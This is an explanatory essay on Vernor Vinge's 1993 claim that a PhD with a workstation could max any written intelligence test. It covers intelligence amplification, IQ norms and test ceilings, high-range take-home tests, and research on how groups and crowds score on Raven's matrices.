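# Could experts with a networked computer max out intelligence tests, and would such gains bring a singularity or a soft takeoff?

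## What did Vernor Vinge claim about an expert with a workstation?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising what people can do intellectually by joining them to computers, networks or other tools, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build a separate artificial mind. Spreadsheets and search engines amplify intelligence, though probably few of their engineers saw their work as a step toward anything superhuman. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University and a well-known science-fiction writer, did see IA that way. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that computers and networks, with people still part of the system, might produce greater-than-human intelligence before anyone built a thinking machine.

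As part of that argument, Vinge said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation (in 1993, a powerful desktop computer for technical work) could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He made the remark in passing and did not return to it, but it is the only place in the paper where he judges a human-computer team by an established measure of intelligence, so his exact wording matters.

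### The paper and its four routes

Vinge gave the paper at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. According to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted people interested in "speculative far-term concepts". The other keynote speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality. The meeting was intended for conjecture, and Vinge's paper contains no experiments.

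His thesis was that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence. He even gave a window: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there:

1. Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
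3. The interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

In the AI route, a computer wakes up on its own. Vinge uses the term "intelligence amplification" for the routes that rely on networks and interfaces, and he makes the workstation remark in the passage where he introduces that term.

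All four routes lead to what Vinge called the Singularity, the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older models of the future stop working. Once minds better than ours drive progress, it speeds up, and they create still better minds on ever shorter time scales. The statistician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, for machines that design machines.

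Vinge considered a superhuman mind the essence of the singularity. Without one, he thought, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge read him as describing ordinary technical progress that keeps accelerating. By Vinge's standard, faster computers and better networks would bring a singularity only if they produced a mind that surpasses human minds.

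### What the sentence says

Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation, even one not connected to a network, could already as a team "probably max any written intelligence test in existence".

To max a test is to reach its highest possible score, or ceiling. A test cannot distinguish between two people who both reach its ceiling. Most intelligence tests report an IQ score, which ranks a person against others of the same age on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two people in three score between 85 and 115.

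Vinge's wording makes the claim bolder than a casual reader might notice. The team has only one human, who has a doctorate in any field and need not be a specialist in puzzles or testing. The bracketed aside removes the network as well, so the team has only what is on the machine and nobody to ask. Elsewhere in the paper, Vinge mentions symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design as tools that had already taken over most low-level drudgery, which gives some idea of the software he had in mind. The word "any" includes the hardest written tests of 1993 as well as the ordinary ones.

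Other words limit the claim. "Probably" makes it a judgement of likelihood. "Written" excludes questions an examiner asks aloud and tasks that use blocks or pictures. "In existence" restricts it to the tests of the day, so a harder test written in 1994 would not have refuted him.

Vinge's claim is the informed guess of a computer scientist who used such machines, rather than a research finding. He doesn't name a test, a score or a time limit, or describe anyone making the attempt. None of the thirty entries in his list of sources is about intelligence testing.

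People who repeat the idea today tend to picture a team of experts online, which is a different claim and an easier one to defend. The team has everything the lone PhD has, plus colleagues and the network. If the lone PhD can max out a test, so can the team, because it can at least have its best member take the test. But the team might succeed where the lone PhD fails, so proof that an isolated PhD in 1993 would have missed some questions would refute Vinge's claim without refuting the one about the networked team.

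The better-equipped team still has to use its resources well, and groups often fail to do so. Vinge knew this, and one of the research projects he recommended was using local networks "to make human teams that really work", by which he meant teams more effective than their members.

The sentence barely changed in later printings. The version in the NASA proceedings matches Vinge's own copy word for word. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a lightly revised text that appears to be the one *Whole Earth Review* ran that winter, has "Ph.D." for "PhD" and drops the exclamation mark. Ten years later he added notes to the essay, which an anthology printed with it as Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*. In those notes he stood by the window of 2005 to 2030, updated his suggestion of human-computer chess teams, and gave what he now considered the best argument against a singularity.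 He wrote nothing about the workstation and the test. By 2003 an expert with a web browser was far better equipped than the one he had imagined, so he may have seen no need to defend the claim, or he may never have thought it mattered much.

### Why IA looked like the easier road

In the surrounding passage, Vinge argues for taking intelligence amplification (IA) as seriously as AI. Every time people get better at finding information and passing it on to others, he writes, "in some sense we have achieved an increase over natural intelligence". His next example is an ordinary educated person who, using a workstation already on sale, reaches the top of the scales that psychologists built for natural intelligence.

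Vinge then compared IA with pure AI. Anyone building an artificial mind must first find out what a mind is and then construct all of it, while IA starts with a mind that already works. In humans, "the hardest development problems have already been solved", by which he must mean solved by evolution. Extending a working system ought to be easier than building a new one from nothing, so he thought it "very likely" that IA was a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. If it is easier, it may also get there first.

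Vinge was most hopeful about the Internet, which he described as a combined human and machine tool. Usenet, a network of discussion groups, already worked as a "group mind" for the people who kept computers running, and he suspected that the systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without it. In the NASA version he wrote that progress on the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". The revised text of the same year omits those words, which were his plainest statement that intelligence amplification (IA) could get there first. He gave no reason for the cut, which may have been for length.

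The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in some sense". A bigger library gives a reader more to draw on but doesn't improve their reasoning, and whether the two together are more intelligent depends on whether the library counts as part of the thinker. Vinge also cited biological precedents, namely A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and Lynn Margulis's view that mutualism drives evolution. He called the precedent "conjectural", which is fair. At most, the examples show that new kinds of thing can grow out of old ones, and they give no reason to think this is the quicker way to a superhuman mind.

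The more serious difficulty is that IA's head start helps most at the beginning. The first gains come easily because the human does the hard part, but continued reliance on the human then limits how far the whole system can go. Vinge's own list of projects illustrates this. A direct link to the brain at 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients and seemed feasible to him. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if researchers learned the fine structure of the visual system and placed an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a channel on top of the brain's existing paths would be, in his words, "vastly more intractable". Yet the interface route seems to need this kind of close coupling. The closer IA comes to its goal, the more it depends on understanding how the brain works, which was supposed to be a problem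 only for AI.

### Older versions of the idea

Vinge tied the idea to a singularity, but others had worked it out decades before. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby noted that machines had long given people physical power far beyond their own muscles, and asked whether they might do something similar for the intellect. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, he could see the answer within seconds. He wanted machines to take over the preparation while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He granted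 that machines alone might dominate in the distant future, but expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work first, which might last 10 years or 500.

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated the person, tools, language, working methods and training as one system to improve. He doubted that native intelligence was what held people back. In one thought experiment, he imagined a cheap pocket device that could find and show any definition from an unabridged dictionary in under three seconds. Anyone allowed to carry it into a vocabulary test would score near the top, and nobody would conclude that the person's mind had changed. Engelbart's strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones, which involves some of the feedback Vinge described but not the explosion.

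### From a test score to a singularity

In this passage, Vinge moves quickly from a test score to the end of the human era. His reasoning raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

**Is the claim about the test true?** This is a factual question, and the answer may differ between 1993 and 2026, between one person and a team, and from test to test. It depends on what is on the computer, the time limit, and whether tools help with the questions.

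Vinge's dates suggest that he did not think a top score would show superhuman intelligence. He believed in 1993 that an expert with a workstation could already max any written test, but in the same paper he said he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005.

The speakers at the symposium had no agreed standard for intelligence either. In the panel discussion that NASA printed, Krueger said that people always define intelligence in terms of speed and test for it that way. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, answered that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. Someone in the audience pointed out that the first adding machine was faster than a human at its one task. Ashby, by contrast, viewed intelligence as "appropriate selection", according to the Principia Cybernetica Web, which gives the correct answer to a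 test question as one example. On that definition, it hardly matters whether the person or the machine produced the right answer, and the team's score counts as the team's intelligence. Vinge himself distinguished a human-level mind that merely runs faster from a mind of a higher kind, and a written test with a maximum score is a poor way to tell them apart.

A team can improve every year as its computer improves without setting off an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each improvement to help the team make the next one sooner or make it larger. In his 2003 notes, Vinge proposed, half joking, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If so, hardware that doubled in effectiveness every two years would add only a fixed amount of usefulness in each two-year period, and progress would continue at a steady pace.

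Runaway gains could still be fast or slow. In the same notes, Vinge called a transition to superhuman control a hard takeoff if it takes "just a few hundred hours" and a soft takeoff if it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be far more open to planning and careful experiment. By 2005 he had shortened both figures, to perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious warning, for a hard takeoff and to years for a soft one. The later definition of a soft takeoff is more useful for IA because it includes a change so gradual that people could disagree about when it began and whether it was over.

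## What does a top score on an intelligence test show?

A raw score on an intelligence test is usually the number of points for correct answers, and it means little without other people's scores on the same questions for comparison. Test publishers therefore give each new test to a norm sample, a group that resembles the general population, and use the results to make tables that convert raw scores into IQ scores. The norm sample for the current Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), the best-known test for adults, was 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025).

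*Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) contains such tables for the children's version, the WISC-V. On Similarities, a subtest about what two things have in common, a child who has just turned six needs 29 points for a mark of 19, three standard deviations above the average for that age. A child who has just turned eleven needs 42. The examiner adds up the marks from several subtests and uses another table to convert the total into the IQ score that is equally rare on a bell curve.

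An IQ score is a rank, like a place in a race, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. Publishers convert raw scores to fit a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 145 to 160. The rank is also relative to a particular sample, which is one reason publishers have had to draw up new tables as raw scores rose over the past century.

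### Where the human scale runs out

The bell curve determines how rare each score is. The table shows how many people would exceed each score, according to the curve, in a sample the size of the WAIS-5's and in a world population of 8.3 billion.

| IQ score | Share of people above it | Expected among 2,020 people | Expected among 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 46 | 189 million |
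| 145 | 1 in 740 | 3 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.06 | 260,000 |
| 180 | 1 in 21 million | 0.0001 | 400 |
| 195 | 1 in 8.3 billion | practically 0 | 1 |

The publisher has data from about three people to rank a score of 145. It probably has none for 160, so that rank depends on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far from the middle. Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in their norm sample reached 150 on any of the test's combined scores.

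Only one living person would be expected to score above an IQ of about 195. Some tables include higher scores, although there is no human reference group for them. The extended norms for the WISC-V go up to 210, a score that only one child in about nine trillion should exceed, and far fewer children than that have ever lived. The highest full-scale IQ among the 108 highly gifted children that Raiford and colleagues studied was 162.

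### A perfect score is a lower bound

The ordinary WISC-V norms can hide differences among high scorers because they cap each subtest score at 19. A six-year-old who earns 29 points on Similarities gets the same score as one who earns all 46, while the extended norms give the second child a 28. When Raiford and colleagues rescored the gifted group with the extended norms, the average full-scale IQ rose by only about a point and a half, but 43 per cent of the children got a higher score.

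A perfect score on a test with a ceiling of 160 shows that the test taker belongs at 160 or above, but not how far above. Designers can raise the ceiling by adding harder questions, and MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes tests of pattern-finding with maximum scores at least four standard deviations above the average of the people who tried them. But some people must still be able to answer the questions, or nobody could establish norms for them. The memory tasks in the previous edition of the adult Wechsler test stop at strings of eight or nine items, because few people can hold more. Several of the AI systems that Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* had already reached that test's ceiling for memory, so the researchers built strings of up to 1,600 items.

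Maxing out a test can mean reaching the highest score in the norm table, which often allows a few mistakes, or getting every question right, which is harder.

The standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of visual patterns, has 60 questions. If a test taker has a 98 per cent chance of getting each question right, and a slip on one question doesn't affect the next, the chance of a perfect score is 0.98 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 30 per cent. Even a superb test taker, who misses little more than one question on average, will therefore usually fall short of a perfect score. With a 99.9 per cent chance on each question, the chance of a perfect score rises to about 94 per cent. If the top of the norm table allows two mistakes, the 98 per cent test taker reaches it about 88 per cent of the time.

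Questions on real tests vary more in difficulty than this. A strong test taker is nearly certain to get most of them right, but less sure of a handful near the end. A single question with a 50% chance of a correct answer halves the chance of a perfect score, however reliable the other answers are. Some questions also have debatable answers. In an analogy or a number series, the test taker has to find the answer the test writer intended, and a computer may find several that fit.

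Vinge's phrase "probably max any written test" could mean answering every question correctly, which is a demanding claim, or reaching the highest score in the norm table, which is a much more modest one.

### What "written" lets in

The tests that psychologists trust most are not written tests in Vinge's sense. Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* page describes the WAIS-5 as individually administered, which means that a trained examiner tests one person at a time. This takes about 45 minutes if only the full-scale IQ is wanted. Some parts, such as the vocabulary questions and the visual patterns, would work on paper, but others would not. In Block Design, people arrange blocks to match a pattern. Running Digits tests memory for spoken numbers, and in Coding people copy symbols by hand under a time limit.

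A team could therefore get perfect scores on every written test and still have no full-scale Wechsler IQ. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave an earlier edition of the Wechsler test to AI models, they had to leave out the subtests that require a hand and a pencil, and could not calculate a score for processing speed.

Many written tests have a strict time limit. The Figure Reasoning Test, which several national branches of Mensa use for admission, gives people 20 minutes for 45 questions, or about 27 seconds each. A person who had to describe each diagram to a workstation, wait for the result and check it would run out of time long before the end, so using the workstation could easily lower their score.

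Time limits also affect what a test measures. Pearson notes that on two of its visual subtests, people of low ability can find the right answers given enough time, so part of the difference between people is how fast they work. Extra time did not help them on the matrix questions. Psychologists have long argued over how much speed matters to intelligence, compared with the level of difficulty a person can reach. Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022) examined whether a time limit changes which abilities produce a good score on the advanced version of Raven's test. If it does, an expert who spends a weekend at a workstation on a 40-minute test has taken a different test, and the norms for the timed one don't apply.

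Vinge's claim is most plausible for written tests with no time limit. These include the ones with the highest advertised ceilings, which amateurs wrote for people to take at home.

### Take-home tests for very high scores

Ronald Hoeflin, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, published the Mega Test in the magazine *Omni* in April 1985 and the harder Titan Test in April 1990. Both existed when Vinge wrote, so his claim about "any" test has to cover them. The Mega Test has 48 questions, half of them verbal analogies and the rest spatial and numerical problems. Hoeflin set no time limit, suggested spending no more than a month, and allowed reference books and pocket calculators.

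Hoeflin meant the test to pick out one person in a million. *Omni* told its readers that 42 correct answers corresponded to an IQ of 176, according to Darryl Miyaguchi's *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*. On Hoeflin's scale, which had a standard deviation of 16, 176 is a one-in-a-million score. Redvaldsen (2020), in *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*, recalculated the norms from the results of 3,258 readers. The average reader got 15 questions right, which Redvaldsen estimated to be an IQ of 137, using the scores some readers had reported from ordinary intelligence tests. He then matched the ranking of the readers above that point to the bell curve. On his norms, 42 correct answers give an IQ of 163, which about one person in 24,000 would reach, roughly forty times as many as one in a million.

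No reader answered all 48 Mega Test questions correctly. The highest score was 45, which Redvaldsen converts to an IQ of 170. He can only give "170+" for 46, 47 and 48, because nobody scored that high. An expert with a workstation who got a perfect score would therefore also get "170+".

Hoeflin designed the Titan Test to be harder than the Mega Test, but Redvaldsen found that its ceiling is lower. A perfect score is 4.0 standard deviations above the average for people who took the Mega Test, but only 3.5 above the average for those who took the Titan. A test's ceiling depends on who took it as well as on its questions, and one explanation Redvaldsen offers is that the Titan attracted a more select group of just 391 readers.

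There are good reasons to doubt that these tests measure general intelligence at all. Redvaldsen cites a correlation of only 0.137 between scores on the Mega Test and the WAIS, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is 0.374 with the Stanford-Binet, another individually administered test, and about 0.56 with two other tests. The narrow range of people who took the Mega Test probably lowers these figures, and errors in the scores they reported may too, but 0.137 is very low. The Mega Society, which Hoeflin founded for people at the one-in-a-million level, itself quotes a 1991 review in which Roger Carlson wrote that Hoeflin's approach "violates many good psychometric principles" by reading too much into weak data from volunteers.

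Reference books make the problem worse. One Mega question asks for the word that relates to a river as "littoral" relates to the sea. Answering it unaided requires already knowing an unusual word, which is a fair sign of wide reading and a quick mind, but a person with a thesaurus can find the word in a minute or two. Redvaldsen counts several of the verbal questions as easy for this reason.

Hoeflin knew that he could not police people in their own homes, and tried to be fair by letting everyone use the same books, but he did not allow computers. His rules for a later test, in *The Ultra Test*, exclude spreadsheets, mathematical software, search engines and help from other people, and he explained that it was "not intended to be a test of computer-using skills". One of its problems asks how many distinct patterns are possible when three of a cube's twelve edges are white and the rest black.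 Without a computer, a person has to reason about the cube's symmetry, but a short program can list all 220 ways to choose three edges and remove the duplicates. Writing that program takes some skill, but not the skill Hoeflin wanted to test. *The Hoeflin Power Test* went further, banning calculators and nearly all use of books and dropping the analogies and number series.

These rules would disqualify Vinge's expert, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce them. In *A Letter from Glen Wooten*, Wooten told Hoeflin that there had never been a way to stop dishonest people from using software, and that a great many of those who qualified for the Mega Society had trained in computer science, mathematics or physics.

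The Internet then did more damage than software had. Cole wrote in *How to Protect High-Range Tests* that half of the Mega and Titan answers were easy to find online and that a new test might stay secret for only days. Wooten suspected that "half" was an exaggeration, but the societies treated the problem as serious. The Mega Society no longer accepts Mega scores from after 1994, and it retired the Titan in 2020. The Prometheus Society's *How to Become a Member* page lists no test that a person could still take.

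As a remedy, Cole also suggested generating endless variants of a problem from some underlying mathematics, so that knowing the answer to one would not help with the next. The mathematics might be "easy for a computer to work out, but difficult for a human". Searching for leaked answers would then be useless, but a person with a workstation would have an advantage because they could compute the answers.

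### From the score to intelligence

Psychologists ask people to solve analogies and cube puzzles because the answers help predict how they will do at other things. The prediction works because mental abilities tend to be correlated. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at spatial puzzles and arithmetic too. Psychologists call the statistical summary of this overlap the general factor, or *g*. Warne (2025), a psychologist who works for a company that sells an IQ test, cites studies in which the general factors from different sets of tests correlated at 0.95 or higher. So when testing people, it hardly matters which good set of tests an examiner uses.

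But these facts describe people who worked alone, without tools. Suppose that vocabulary and spatial puzzles correlate at 0.6. A person who scores four standard deviations above average on vocabulary should then score about 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 above average on the puzzles, equivalent to an IQ of 136. A person who is one standard deviation above average on vocabulary may also reach four with the pocket dictionary that Engelbart imagined. Their expected score on the puzzles is still only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 above average, equivalent to an IQ of 109, because a dictionary doesn't help with spatial reasoning. An examiner who saw only the two vocabulary scores would predict the same puzzle score for both people and badly overestimate the second.

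A workstation can do more than a dictionary, so it would raise more of the scores, but still unevenly. It would raise the arithmetic score by a huge amount but, in 1993, might not have raised the score on a shape puzzle at all. The person's abilities would no longer rise and fall together in the way the norms depend on.

The same statistics that point to a general ability in people can point to something else in another population. A general factor does appear when one compares many AI models across many tests, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that it is largely a proxy for model size. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that compares human and artificial intelligence, concludes that the evidence on AI systems supports "artificial achievement and expertise" better than it supports intelligence. A high score with a workstation is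 likewise an achievement, but how much general ability it reflects remains to be shown.

One reply is that the expert and the workstation answered the questions together, so their score measures what the pair can do. Drivers can wear glasses for an eye test if they will wear them on the road, and a scientist who always has a computer at hand will have it for real problems too. Ashby, who viewed intelligence as appropriate selection, would presumably have agreed. Redvaldsen adds that skill with dictionaries and encyclopedias probably correlates with intelligence, so a test that allows them may still rank people in roughly the right order.

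The reply is correct about the pair's performance on the test. If a person with a workstation can solve every problem in a booklet, then the pair can solve problems of that kind, even if the computer did some of the work. But the result can't be treated as an ordinary IQ score. Calling it "170" ranks the pair among people who had no workstation, and implies that the pair will do as well at everything else as a person with that score would. A fair rank would need a norm sample of people with the same equipment. The Mega Test came close to this for books, because everyone in its sample could use them, but its weak correlation with the WAIS suggests that even a rank among people with the same resources may reveal little about general ability.

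Showing that a person with a networked computer is more intelligent than the person alone would take more evidence than a top score. The pair would have to do well on many kinds of problems, including new ones with no published answers, and on tasks outside the tests where scores normally predict performance.

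## Could experts with an ordinary networked computer get every answer right?

Nobody appears to have given intelligence tests to a PhD using a 1993 workstation. Any judgment of Vinge's claim therefore has to start from the kinds of questions in the tests and how a computer without modern AI can help with each. In 1993 an expert could use reference works on disc, a spreadsheet, mathematical software and a programming language. Ten or fifteen years later, the expert could also use a web browser and a search engine. It is fairest to Vinge to assume written questions and plenty of time.

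### Looking up, calculating and copying

Vocabulary questions are the easiest to max out. Oxford University Press began selling its largest English dictionary on compact disc in 1992, so an isolated workstation could already do what Engelbart had imagined for his pocket device, and a network adds almost nothing. Experts might still lose a few points on questions with two defensible answers. "Sanction" can mean either to permit or to punish, and if a multiple-choice question offers both, the expert must guess which the writer meant. A second expert can help with that guess and catch careless slips.

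The network helps more with general knowledge than with any other kind of question. In 1993, an encyclopedia on disc would have covered most of what test writers ask, which tends to be things an educated adult might know. The web had only a few hundred sites and was little help with the rest. The expert's best hope was to ask a colleague from a different field or the readers of a Usenet group, who might take a day to reply. Search engines removed most of that difficulty around the end of the decade. Since then, one person with a browser has been able to answer almost any factual question on a test, and a second person adds little.

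The arithmetic questions on tests such as the Wechsler are short word problems. For example, if three pumps empty a tank in eight hours, how long would four take? The examiner reads the problem aloud and allows no paper, so part of the difficulty is remembering the numbers. If the problem were printed, a PhD would hardly need a computer to get the answer, six hours. A colleague might help only by noticing a misread question.

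Digit span, in which people repeat strings of digits forwards, backwards or in numerical order, changes even more. An expert allowed to type the digits as they come could repeat any string perfectly, and reverse or sort it with one command. A pencil would do nearly as well, and a network or a colleague would add nothing. The perfect score would not measure the expert's memory at all.

Coding, the timed symbol-copying task, is the only one where a computer doesn't help. The score depends on how fast the test-taker's hand moves, and looking at a screen would slow them down. A short script could finish a keyboard version immediately, but that would be a different task. A second expert can't help unless the rules let two people write on the same sheet.

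### Finding the rule

Number series are harder to judge. One standard method is to subtract each number from the next. The series 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 has differences of 4, 6, 8 and 10, which rise by 2 each time, so the next difference is 12 and the next number is 42. A spreadsheet does this instantly, and a short program can also try ratios, sums of earlier terms, and two alternating series. These methods probably cover most of the series in ordinary tests.

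The method can also give an answer the test writer didn't intend. Given 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, a program that keeps taking differences until only one is left, and assumes that this last difference stays constant, continues with 31. That is the right answer to a well-known problem about dividing a circle, but nearly every test writer who printed the series would want 32. Other series have little to do with arithmetic. In 3, 3, 5, 4, 4, the numbers are the lengths of the words "one" to "five". A person may see this in a moment, but a program would miss it unless its author had thought of spelling.

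A second expert helps here because people get stuck on different things. The network also helps. The mathematician Neil Sloane published a handbook of integer sequences in 1973, and in 1994, shortly after Vinge made his claim, he set up an email service that looked up a sequence and sent back its possible rules.

Matrix puzzles, such as Raven's, are the biggest obstacle to Vinge's claim. The test taker sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the piece that completes it. An expert with a 1993 workstation and a scanner could copy the page, but could not buy a program that would solve the puzzle. They could type in a description of each figure, as a list of shapes, counts, shadings and angles, and have the computer search for rules that hold across every row. That might help on the hardest puzzles, where several rules operate at once. But much of the difficulty is in deciding what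 to describe. An expert who hasn't noticed that line thickness matters will leave it out, and then the program can't find a rule about it.

Writing programs to solve such puzzles was still a suitable exercise for advanced students two decades later. *Using Human Computation to Acquire Novel Methods for Solving Visual Analogy Problems* describes a graduate class in artificial intelligence in autumn 2014, whose students wrote 224 programs to attempt 123 problems modelled on Raven's. A good programmer with months to spare might have written something useful in 1993, but the PhD holder Vinge describes could be from any field. A search engine doesn't help either, unless someone has posted the answers to that test. So on matrices, an expert with a workstation is not much better than an expert alone, and a second person would probably help more than the computer.

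On similarities questions, examiners usually give full marks for a general category and fewer for a surface feature, so for a canal and a railway, "both are transport routes" would score higher than "both are long". A thesaurus adds little, because an educated adult can already think of the categories it suggests. The expert still lacks the examiner's scoring guide. A colleague can help choose between two phrasings, but the network helps only if the guide has leaked.

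### Five experts and one hard question

Suppose each of five experts has a 30 per cent chance of solving a hard question, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so at least one finds the answer 83 per cent of the time. If the others recognise the answer when they see it, the team also succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If the team goes by majority vote instead, at least three experts must find the answer on their own, which happens only 16 per cent of the time. That is worse than the 30 per cent chance of success if one member, picked at random, answers for the team.

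A group's score depends largely on whether its members can recognise a right answer that they could not find themselves. They often can. If one person suggests "count the letters" for the series, the others can check that rule against each number. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". It appears in the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people fail alone and that small groups solve far more often after discussion. People recognise right answers less reliably on similarities questions, where nothing in the question proves that one phrasing deserves full marks.

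On a multiple-choice test, a team can also choose the most popular answer, even without a majority. With eight options, and mistakes spread evenly over the seven wrong ones, our five experts succeed about 43 per cent of the time, because two votes are often enough. But test writers include wrong options that look right. If everyone who errs picks the same tempting option, the figure falls back to 16 per cent, and adding voters lowers it further, to below 2 per cent with 25 people.

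Voting is much better at removing slips. Suppose three people each have a 98 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and their slips are independent. Taking a majority vote raises the chance of a perfect score on the standard Raven's from about 30 per cent to about 93 per cent. A sensible team would therefore save discussion for the hard questions and settle the easy ones by vote.

All these figures rest on a weak assumption, that team members succeed or fail independently. Five physicists who trained together will tend to miss the same things. If a shared blind spot keeps the whole team from answering half of the hard questions, and each member has a 60 per cent chance on the other half, each person still succeeds 30 per cent of the time overall. But the team's success rate drops from 83 per cent to 49. Larger groups may suffer more from this. In PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit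 more accurate decision making*, the biologist Iain Couzin explains that groups that grow too large can rely so heavily on information their members share that it dominates the decision.

A team can also lose correct answers while working together. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes three ways for a group to work. Members can work alone and pool their answers, as in a vote. One member can attempt a problem and pass it to others for checking. Or each person's choices can affect everyone else's, as when several people fill in one Sudoku grid. Most intelligence-test questions suit the checking arrangement, which needs little coordination, but a member who has the right answer must still speak up and persuade the rest. If the team adopts a correct answer only four times in five, its 83 per cent falls to 67.

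Getting every answer right is harder still. On ten questions of this difficulty, a team with an 83 per cent chance of answering each one correctly has only a 16 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Raising that to about 90 per cent would take thirteen such experts who shared no blind spots and always recognised a correct answer when one of them found it.

### What groups score on matrix tests

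The best evidence on teams comes from several researchers who gave groups Raven's matrices, a kind of question that an ordinary computer barely helps with. In *Crowd IQ* (2012), Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues used the answers of 138 British teenagers who had taken the 60-question standard version separately. They drew crowds at random, took the most common answer to each question, and scored the result as one person's test. The score rose quickly with crowd size and levelled off at about 14 people, at an IQ of around 115.

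In crowds of mixed ability, the best member usually beat the vote. When members had similar scores, such as 110 to 120, the vote beat the best member by a wide margin. That is encouraging for a team of experts, who are likely to be close in ability. But among people who scored between 80 and 90, very large crowds did worse than somewhat smaller ones. Bachrach and colleagues suspected that wrong answers to the difficult questions had received more votes than the right ones, as one would expect from the 25-person vote.

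In a companion paper, also called *Crowd IQ* for short, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) tried the same thing with strangers on the Internet. They posted the 36 harder questions one by one on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for small paid tasks, and 175 people took part. A small crowd outscored 99 per cent of the general population, which corresponds to an IQ of about 135. The workers did better when told that wrong answers would hurt their reputation on the site. They could also decline a question after seeing it, so the crowd partly selected its own experts, which no ordinary test taker can do.

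*The collective intelligence of random small crowds* (Vercammen, Ji and Burgman, 2019) repeated the exercise with all 60 questions and over 8,000 answers, and found a smaller gain. Combining six answers per question gave an IQ of about 115. Fifty of the workers had completed the whole test, so the researchers could compare groups with their own members. Groups of more than six people beat their average member, but they did not beat their best member at any size.

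This version of the test may have been too easy to show how well these groups could do, as Vercammen and colleagues acknowledge. An 18-year-old who gets 56 of the 60 questions right is only at the 75th percentile, so four questions separate everyone in the top quarter. A few able people who check each other's work should therefore have a good chance of a perfect score on the standard Raven's, with or without a workstation. The advanced version, which has harder questions, would be a better test of Vinge's claim.

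None of these people could talk to one another. In the first of two studies in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), groups of three worked on matrix puzzles together and averaged 11.1 points. On matrix puzzles they did alone, the members averaged 8.9 and the best member of each group averaged 11.7. The two sets of puzzles may not have been equally hard, but talking apparently raised the groups to roughly the level of their best member and no higher.

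Groups can do better than that when members can tell from the problem who is right. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to work out which number each of ten letters stood for by proposing equations and seeing the results. Groups of three needed fewer attempts than the best of three individuals, though groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), people had to infer a general rule from examples. Four-person groups only matched the second-best of four individuals at finding correct rules, although they matched the best at rejecting implausible ones. Many rules can fit the same examples, so a member with the right one may have trouble proving it. Matrix puzzles and number series seem to fall between these two cases.

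### Is there a general ability of groups?

A team that excels at matrices might still be poor at everything else. Among individuals, the general factor links performance on different tests, and Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have a similar factor. They gave 40 groups of three a range of tasks for up to five hours, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. They then repeated the study with 152 groups of two to five people. The two studies had 699 participants in total.

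Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, about as much as in tests of individuals. This factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the highest scorer (0.19). It was more closely related to how evenly the members shared the conversation and how well they judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes. If that is right, choosing team members with PhDs would do little for the team's general ability.

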